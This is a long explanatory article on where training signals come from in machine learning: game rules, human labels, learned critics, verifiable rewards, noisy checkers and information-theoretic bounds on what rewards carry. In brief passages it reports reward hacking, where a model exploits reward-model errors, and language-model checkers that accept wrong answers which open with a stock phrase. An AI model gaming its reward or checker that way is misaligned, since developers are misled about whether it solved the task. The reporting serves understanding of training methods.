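# External training signals in machine learning: game rules, human labels and learned critics

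## What counts as a training signal from outside

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve from data and feedback, usually because nobody can write down the desired behaviour in advance. Training adjusts numbers in the program, such as the weights of a neural network. If a chess program plays a million games against itself but never receives the results, training has no basis for favouring one move over another. An external training signal is anything from outside the learner that changes what it learns. It can be a result determined by a rule, a label from a person, or real data.

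The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions or writes text, and training is supposed to improve it. In a chess program, the policy maps a position to a move, and in a chatbot, it maps the conversation so far to the next piece of text. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

### Right answers and scores

In supervised learning, the learner receives questions with their right answers. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the training set as pairs (x, y). In their character recognition example, x is a small image and y is one of the 95 printable characters. The learner searches a space of candidate functions for one with a low average loss on these pairs. The loss measures how far a prediction is from y. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and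 1 for a wrong one. The function is meant to work on new images of the same kind as well.

Reinforcement learning is for cases where no right answers are available but somebody or something can score an attempt. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around an unfamiliar place looking for phone reception while watching the signal indicator. A reading of two bars rates the spot where the person is standing, but doesn't show where the best spot is or even which way to walk next. Formally, R(x) is an unknown function giving the signal strength at location x, and the goal is to find the location x* where R is highest. The learner can only pick an x and observe R(x). In the supervised version, the person would get the best spots for a set of example neighbourhoods.

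A reinforcement learner has to explore because it can identify the best action only by comparing it with others. Finding the spot with the best reception likewise means trying several spots, including some bad ones, whereas someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on reaching the name. The learner's choices also determine which data it gets, while in supervised learning the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

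Hiding the right answer and giving more reward for a smaller loss turns any supervised task into a reinforcement task. Barto and Dietterich see little point in doing so, since it makes the problem harder. If the answer is one of 95 characters, a reward of 0 for a wrong guess still leaves 94 possibilities. The reverse conversion doesn't work in general, because a score for one attempt doesn't contain the answer that would have scored best.

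### Three sources, and the trouble with "critic"

The scores and answers used in training come from reward rules, human labels, or real data. A reward rule is a fixed procedure that computes the reward without any learning, such as the scoring of a game, a proof checker, or a unit test (a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should). For human labels, people write example answers, rate outputs, or say which of two outputs they prefer. A policy can imitate real data, such as photographs, directly, or learn from it through a second network that is trained on the data and scores the policy's output.

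A learned evaluator is any trained network that scores outputs. It sits between the source of the training signal and the policy. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes this arrangement in two families of methods that developed separately. Actor-critic methods train a policy alongside a network that predicts its future reward. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator of, say, images alongside a network that tries to tell those images from real ones. In GANs and many actor-critic methods, only the evaluator has direct access to the real images or the rewards, and the other network learns solely from the evaluator's error signals. Pfau and Vinyals note that in some actor-critic methods the evaluator only supplies a baseline for comparison, so the actual reward does reach the policy.

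The literature makes this question harder to discuss than it needs to be, because it uses the word "critic" for at least three different networks:

- A value function predicts the reward still to come from a given state. It is the "critic" of actor-critic methods, and it learns from rewards that the policy has actually collected.
- A reward model predicts how people would rate an output, and it learns from their labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, speak of "critic models" for networks that score or rank answers to questions about images. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) classes the earlier LLaVA-Critic, whose training data Wang and colleagues reuse, as a reward model.
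- A discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and its verdict trains the generator. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, put a differently trained network in its place and called it a critic. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) keeps both words, "discriminator" for the original GAN and "critic" for the Wasserstein version. The Wasserstein network gives a score of which only the differences matter, where the original gives a probability, but both learn from real and generated examples.

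The meanings of "critic" can conflict within a single algorithm. *ACtuAL* (2017) trains a generator, a discriminator and a critic as three separate networks, so taking "critic" to mean "discriminator" leads to misreading the method. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) uses "critic" for a model that writes feedback in words, and sometimes for the feedback itself. Naming each network after what it learned to predict is safer, with "learned evaluator" as the broader term. That term also covers the AI judge, a general language model that grades outputs on request without training on labels for the task.

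"Adversarial training" is ambiguous too. In work on robustness, it means training a classifier on inputs perturbed to fool it. From here on, it always means training a generator against a discriminator.

### Bits, and what processing cannot do

To ask whether an evaluator adds information, one needs a measure of information, and the standard one comes from Claude Shannon. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average surprise of its outcomes:

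H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, each with probability p(x). For a fair coin, the sum is exactly 1 bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since its result is usually easy to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that entropy is also a lower bound on the average length of the message needed to communicate the outcome.

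Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus whatever entropy remains, on average, after one has seen Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin out of sight, and Ben glimpses it and calls out a result that is right nine times in ten, whichever side came up. His call reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry 1 bit if he were always right and none if he were guessing.

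Now let Carla hear Ben over a bad line and write down what she thinks he said, again with one error in ten. Her note matches the coin 82% of the time (both of them right, or both wrong so that the errors cancel), and it carries only about 0.32 bits. She could have a perfect line, a powerful computer and a year to think about Ben's call, and her note would still not rise above 0.53 bits. This is the data processing inequality. When X, Y and Z form a chain X → Y → Z, so that Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

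I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Whatever one does to Y, one cannot get more out of it about X than it already held.

The inequality is guaranteed only if Carla's note depends on the coin solely through Ben. If she also saw the coin herself, even briefly, her note could well be more accurate than his call.

### A test for sources

Dependencies in a real training run are often unclear, so a cruder test is useful. A source supplies information if changing it while holding everything else fixed would change what the system learns.

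A reward rule supplies information, as reversing the scoring in noughts and crosses shows. If three in a row loses instead of winning, and the network, training procedure and number of games stay the same, the new policy will avoid the lines that the original policy tried to complete.

Human labels also supply information, even though the policy never sees them. In a set of paired summaries, for example, the labels mark which summary people preferred. If every label were swapped, a reward model that fit the swapped labels would rank summaries in roughly the opposite order, and a policy trained against it would drift towards the summaries that people disliked.

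In a Wasserstein GAN, information about the real data reaches the generator only through a learned evaluator. Arjovsky and colleagues trained theirs on photographs of bedrooms. By default, the evaluator gets five updates for each update of the generator, and each of the five uses a batch of 64 real photographs. The generator's update uses random noise and the evaluator's scores, but no photographs. The generator would still learn to produce kitchens if the evaluator were trained on photographs of kitchens instead.

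One can also apply the test to the evaluator itself. Swapping in a different evaluator would certainly change the policy. But an evaluator is the product of its data, starting weights, design and training procedure, including the random numbers used in training. If all of these stay fixed, there is no other evaluator to swap in. Whatever the evaluator passes on must therefore come from one of them or from the computation that combined them.

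The test is too broad, because changing the random seed also changes the network's final weights, even though the seed contains no knowledge of noughts and crosses. It helps to check whether the behaviour changes in a corresponding way. Reversing the rule reverses the play, while changing the seed only varies it slightly, in no particular direction.

The test also differs from entropy. The rules of chess are fixed and known, so they have no entropy in Shannon's sense, and Finzi and colleagues observe that on his theory an object that isn't random must contain no information. This is awkward because AlphaZero learned superhuman play from the rules of its games and a learning algorithm, with no human games to study. The test avoids this problem by treating the actual rules as one option among many that a designer could have supplied, though it doesn't explain where all the skill came from.

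### Sources that are easy to overlook

Some sources pass the test even though they don't look like training signals. The largest is probably the pretrained model, a network that has learned from a large body of text or images before the training in question begins. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the policy and the reward model often start from the same pretrained checkpoint. To make the reward model, developers typically replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single score, and keep everything else the network learned in pretraining.

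Wang and colleagues came close to directly testing the effect of starting weights. They trained several models on the same preference data, about 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, the version that started from ThinkLite-VL-7B scored 58.8, and the version that started from MiMo-VL-RL scored 71.9. Much of that gap presumably existed before the preference training began, but the starting weights still count as a source of the model's ability, and it would be a serious mistake to credit the final score to the 40,000 labels.

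Some of the labels in that dataset came from people and others from GPT-based annotators, so part of what looks like human judgement is the output of another model with its own pretraining.

The choice of tasks and prompts is also a source of outside signal. Barto and Dietterich point out that a training set carries information about both the right outputs for certain inputs and which inputs occur. A character recogniser trained on printable ASCII characters never sees a Greek or Hebrew letter, which indicates what it will have to recognise in use. No single label contains that information. In reinforcement learning the learner picks its own actions, but someone still picks the games, maths problems or user requests. Replacing coding problems with geometry problems produces a different policy even if the reward rule stays the same.

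The designer also shapes training from outside. In supervised learning, as Barto and Dietterich say, the designer chooses the space of candidate functions in the hope that it contains a good one. In reinforcement learning, the designer also chooses the reward rule, often in small ways that are easy to miss. For example, Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the reward for agreeing with the preference label and 10% for laying out the answer in the required format. The researchers, not the annotators, chose that format, and the reward trained the model to use it.

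When the training signal comes from human labels, people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a policy learns from the reward model. If these steps form a chain, the data processing inequality applies. Swamy and colleagues conclude that passing through the reward model can then only lose information, and that generating fresh outputs from the policy cannot create any. Yet they also report that this procedure keeps outperforming methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. This raises the question of whether a policy can learn anything from an evaluator trained on labels that it could not have learned from the labels themselves.

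## Fixed reward rules in games, mathematics and code

A program can learn a game such as chess without human labels, because the rules determine the result of every finished game. The same approach works in the parts of mathematics and programming where a short piece of code can check an answer, although that check can be wrong. Even in games, a perfect rule doesn't guarantee that the program will learn to play well.

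### What the rules of a game supply

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the board, and who wins. Only the result is used as a reward. The other rules make up a simulator, which lets a program look ahead and play millions of games against itself.

AlphaGo, which DeepMind published in 2016, used the rules of Go but also learned from people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, says that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo puts the human data at about 30 million positions from an online Go server. A separate value function learned to predict the winner of games that the policy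 played against itself. In March 2016, a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting from random weights and random play. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built in: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the game's symmetries, such as the fact that rotating the board does not change the game. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

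To see what human games contributed, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture on expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, choosing the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same learning algorithm that had started from human games. That match is weaker evidence against using human data because AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted features.

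*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The team stopped using symmetries, because rotating a chess position changes its meaning, and trained a separate network for each game. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

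| Training run | Games of self-play | Positions in the training batches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1.4 billion | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 6.3 billion | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 2.9 billion | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 2.9 billion | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 2.9 billion | 34 hours |

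The position counts are the number of batches times the batch size, so a position counts again each time training reuses it. The times are short more because of the hardware than because the task is easy. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games for AlphaZero.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero uses a single network as both policy and value function. For a position s, the network computes a list p, with a probability for each move, and a number v, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps.

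1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations of the game, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U encourages exploration:

   U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

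Here P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and c is a constant. U is therefore higher for moves with a high probability and few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, or the rules supply the score if the game is over.

2. **Play.** The program turns the visit counts into a second list of probabilities, π. If 600 of the 800 simulations began with the same move, that move gets a probability of 0.75. The program draws its actual move from π and does the same for the other side.

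3. **Scoring.** At the end of the game, the rules give the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

4. **Training.** The program stores each position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

   l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

   where this c is a different constant, which sets the strength of the last term.

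The first term of the loss trains the value function. If the network estimates v = 0.3 and the player goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and training lowers v for similar positions. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the policy to match the search's move probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from.

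Only one of the two targets, z, comes from outside the system, which computes the other, π, using its network and the simulator. π is a useful target because the search plays far better than the network does alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the larger AlphaGo Zero network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search and 5,185 with search.

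The external and internal parts of the training signal overlap more than the formula implies. The rules also influence π directly whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. And in AlphaGo Zero, z sometimes depended on the program's own value function, because the program resigned games that the function rated as clearly lost. If that rating was wrong, the recorded loss could have reinforced the error. To guard against this, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of the games and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would have been in games the program could have won.

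### Answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers

Language models can learn from fixed rules too, through a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the standard arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The model writes a response to a problem, and an automatic checker, or verifier, gives the response a reward of 1 if it looks correct and 0 if it doesn't. For a maths problem, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the right one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against unit tests.

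Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several responses to the same problem. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, two of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

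DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. It used two reward rules, one for accuracy and one for format. In maths problems, the accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the model had to write that answer in a set form, such as inside a box. In programming problems, it depended on whether the code passed predefined tests. The model received the format reward for placing its reasoning between two markers that separated it from the answer.

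DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a neural reward model. It reported that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of solving the problem. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. With the rules alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The AIME suits this kind of training well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can check with little risk of error. DeepSeek did add reward models for DeepSeek-R1, its general-use model, because no simple rule can grade a reply to an everyday request.

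Programs that check mathematical answers or code need more human input than the rules of chess do. One set of rules covers every game of chess, but an answer checker needs a correct answer for each problem, and someone has to decide what code should do before anyone can write tests for it. The checker uses a fixed rule to compare an answer with the answer key, but the key itself is closer to a human label.

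A proof checker can verify a proof without a reference solution. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The statements still to be proved replaced the board position, the next step of the proof replaced the move, and Lean determined whether the proof was complete. Each proof that passed became training data for the next round. To get enough problems, DeepMind had another language model translate maths problems written in ordinary language into Lean.

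At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. Lean checks only the formal statement, so if a translator leaves out a condition, a valid proof may establish a different theorem from the intended one. This does little harm during training, because the mistaken version is still something to prove or disprove, but it matters much more when someone wants the answer to the original question.

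### When the rule is only a proxy

Checkmate is the definition of winning in chess, so a program that delivers it can't have exploited a flaw in the rule. Researchers sometimes adjust a game's rules for training. Silver and colleagues used a Go scoring method that works for any final position, because the usual human methods need the players to settle their boundaries first. They also scored very long games of chess and shogi as draws. These changes were small, and the programs still played well under normal rules.

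In mathematics and code, the developer wants a correct solution, but the rule only checks whether the final answer matches the answer key or whether the code passes a particular set of tests. A checker can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Rule-based checkers are especially prone to false negatives, such as rejecting 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. Language models used as checkers tend to produce false positives. Cai and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which such checkers accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step."

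Xu and colleagues found that more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. This is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Suppose half of a model's answers pass, all of them correctly, and 38% of the rest are also right. Out of 100 answers, 69 are then right and the checker rejects 19 of those, so its false negative rate is about 28%.

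Cai and colleagues model these errors with two numbers. The false positive rate ρ₀ is the chance that a wrong response gets a reward of 1, and the false negative rate ρ₁ is the chance that a right response gets 0. If R* is the reward that a perfect checker would give and R̃ is the one that the policy receives, then on average

E[R̃ | R*] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · R* + ρ₀

The first experiments used ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, so a right response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. This shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.7. Replacing each observed reward R̃ with (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) corrects for this. An accepted response then earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, which brings the averages back to exactly 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones.

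Cai and colleagues argue that uncorrected noise biases training. By their own formula, though, errors at constant rates should mostly weaken the training signal. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the average update, so the original signal remains at 70% of its strength. Errors that depend on how the response looks are more dangerous. If a checker usually rejects decimals, for instance, the policy can learn to avoid them.

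An experiment by Cai and colleagues with errors of this second kind supports the distinction. Their reward rule rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as decimals or answers without a box. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, and tested it on six maths benchmarks. Its average score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after training on the faulty rewards. With either of their two corrections, it scored more than 31%.

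They also tested checkers with natural errors. The main checker was a fixed rule, and a small language model called TinyV took a second look at some of the answers that the rule had rejected. Cai and colleagues compared this arrangement with the rule alone and with a language model as the only judge. In a further version, they used TinyV's findings to estimate the false negative rate and corrected the training updates accordingly. These are the average scores on the six benchmarks, in percent:

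| Model | Before training | Rule alone | Language-model judge | Rule with second look | Second look and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The uncorrected rule produced most of the improvement and beat the language-model judge on every model. Llama did worse after training with the judge than it had before training. The second check on its own lowered the score for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers.

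Some of the gains from the correction may come from a change in the training method and not from better handling of the checker's errors. If the estimated false negative rate is 0.2, the correction gives accepted responses a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. These weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so the correction would have no effect if GRPO subtracted the group average as usual. Cai and colleagues therefore left the subtraction out of the corrected runs.

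Unit tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed a bug. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems with many failures, but it still amounts to at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A policy trained on tests with the same flaws would lose reward for correct work.

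### Nim, where a perfect rule was not enough

Nim is a children's game with an exact rule for winning and a simple solution. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The smallest version started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters.

Charles Bouton published the winning strategy in 1901. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, one below the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can make every column even, and that move wins. The starting heaps are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001, so the first column has one 1 and the last has five. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves an even number in every column.

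The programs did well with five heaps and badly with seven. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhou and Riis report that the value function's accuracy in telling winning positions from losing ones reached 90% with five heaps, passed 60% with six and stayed near 50% with seven, no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the policy's first choice was a winning move about as rarely as a random choice would be. The game has only 645,120 positions at that size, far fewer than chess.

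The failure isn't obvious from match results. The seven-heap program got better at beating its earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off. Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any position. In their example, a board has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A program can easily memorise the winning first move, which is to take both counters from the larger heap, but to judge later positions it has to know whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

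Odd-or-even questions are difficult for neural networks because seeing only part of the input gives no hint of the answer. A chessboard with one corner covered still gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Nim a single hidden counter can change who is winning.

The training signal makes this worse. The rules always determine the winner correctly, but the loop uses that result as the label for every earlier position in the game. When both sides play badly, a player often wins from a position that was theoretically lost, so the value function learns from a wrong label. In earlier experiments on strings of 100 binary digits, Zhou and Riis found that their network couldn't learn to tell odd from even once more than 5% of the labels were wrong.

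Zhou and Riis acknowledge that none of this proves AlphaZero's method can't master Nim, and note that a proper test would have to try many more settings and network designs. The network's input also makes a large difference. In Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration *NIM*, a network given only the current position stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn to respond to the opponent's last move so that every column is even again.

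## How much information a reward carries

A perfectly accurate reward can still carry very little information. A game of Nim ends in a win or a loss, no matter how many moves the players made. The amount of information a learner gets from that result depends on how likely the learner was to win.

### Hearing the answer, or only "right" or "wrong"

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and a policy gives each the same probability. The policy's pass rate p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 1/1000. Supervised learning shows the policy the right answer. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so this answer carries about 10 bits.

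In reinforcement learning, the policy picks an answer and finds out only whether it was right. "Right" would also carry about 10 bits, because it identifies the answer, but the policy gets that result only once in 1,000 attempts. "Wrong" rules out one answer in 1,000 and carries about 0.0014 bits. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives the entropy:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

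For p = 1/1000, this is about 0.011 bits, almost 900 times less than the right answer carries.

| Pass rate p | Bits from the right answer | Average bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/1000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 1/2, with two equally likely answers, "wrong" identifies the right answer just as well as "right" does.

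On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as a verdict on a guess, since anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The formulas can seem to favour reinforcement learning when p is above one half. At p = 0.9, for example, −log₂ p is 0.15 bits, while H(p) is 0.47 bits. But 0.15 bits is the information gained when the likely answer turns out to be right. If there is one other answer, with a probability of 0.1, learning that it is the right one carries 3.3 bits, and the average over both cases is also 0.47 bits.

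A policy can also find the right answer by trial and error and then train on it as if somebody had supplied it. But as the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out, finding it takes about 1/p attempts, so the 10 bits in this example are still spread over about 1,000 attempts.

### Keeping the pass rate near one half

Self-play solves this problem in games. In a game without draws, a program that plays against a copy of itself wins half the time, so each result carries close to 1 bit unless moving first is a large advantage. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps p near one half throughout training. Against a fixed, much stronger opponent, the program might win one game in 100, and each result would carry only 0.08 bits on average. If the program later became much stronger than that opponent, the results would again carry almost no information.

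A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, so AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games produced at most 4.9 million bits of results, or about 0.6 megabytes, not counting the denser targets that it computed by tree search. A full bit per game doesn't guarantee learning, because games between two equally bad Nim players also have unpredictable results.

Maths problems don't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to choose problems that it solves some of the time. This matters especially in GRPO, where the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one is right. With eight attempts, this probability is below 1% at p =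 1/2 but 92% at p = 1/100.

### Schulman's bound

In September 2025, the AI researcher John Schulman extended the argument to long answers in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article published by his employer, Thinking Machines. For policy gradient methods such as GRPO, his bound limits the information in an episode, meaning one attempt from the question to the reward.

1. After an episode, the method changes the weights in proportion to G = S · Adv. S is the score vector, ∇ log p(τ), which has one entry for each weight and gives the direction that makes the response τ more probable. Adv, the advantage, is a single number, such as the reward minus the group's average.
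2. The learner doesn't know the reward function R, which determines the reward for each possible response. The policy wrote τ before receiving any reward for it. Given the training history up to that point, S therefore carries no information about R.
3. G is computed from S and Adv, so the data processing inequality gives I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history). Because S alone reveals nothing about R, the right-hand side equals I(Adv; R | S, history).
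4. A quantity can't reveal more than its own entropy, so the update carries at most H(Adv) bits about R. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B, or 1 bit when there are only two.

A longer score vector doesn't increase the information a reward carries. An update to a model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion entries, but the learner could have computed the score vector's direction before seeing the reward. The reward only determines whether to move the weights in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Subtracting a group average adds no information either, since eight right-or-wrong results contain at most 8 bits however they are combined.

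Schulman's team trained a model on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million episodes, so Schulman puts its total at 5.3 million bits. Its separate format reward could have added up to one more bit per episode.

Even these totals may be too high. *sft v rl* considers a simple case in which each problem has exactly one right final answer. If 32 attempts give 32 different answers, at most one can be right, so there are only 33 possible patterns of results, which carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5, bits. The total for the MATH run would then be about 50,000 bits.

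The counts cover only information about the reward function. The text of the problems and the model's pretraining also shape the score vector. One bit can cause a large and complicated change in behaviour because most of the content of that change was already in the model.

### Training very few numbers

If rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold all of it. Schulman's team tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weight matrices as they are and trains a small addition to each:

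W′ = W + γBA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B has one column and A has one row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers.

On MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning with the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. With Qwen3-8B-Base and a larger, harder set of problems, training progressed almost identically for adapters of different sizes and for the full model. But in supervised learning, small adapters fell behind on large datasets.

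These results fit the bound but don't test it closely. Schulman cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 19 times the 320,000 bits counted for MATH.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains a short list of numbers and uses fixed random matrices to turn it into changes throughout the model. Using reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Training 120 numbers brought it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

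It is unclear how much the 13 numbers improved GSM8K accuracy. Morris and colleagues report the untrained model's score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in a results table. If the higher figure is correct, the gain is only about 3 points, and the small supervised updates made the model worse. The same table lists 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model, so the text may give the wrong baseline.

Results on harder problems are more convincing. After training on difficult maths problems, the same 7B model had these average scores on six benchmarks, one of them GSM8K:

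| Numbers trained | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training only 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training. In the GSM8K run, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards. Everything it learned from them had to fit into those 13 parameters, which hold 208 bits in total at 16 bits each.

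A change that small can matter if the model only needs to select something it can already do. If a model has eight ways of approaching a problem, 3 bits are enough to identify the best one, however complicated it is. Morris and colleagues suggest that their models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly needed a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the experiments used maths, so they don't show that 13 numbers would be enough for other subjects.

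### Inefficient, or well aimed?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a much less favourable conclusion from the small number of bits a reward carries. He compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of existing text and then sees the right one. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but Ord estimates that each token carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining, since the model can already guess much of what comes next.

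In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single right-or-wrong result, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks that AI agents could do at the time, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same training time.

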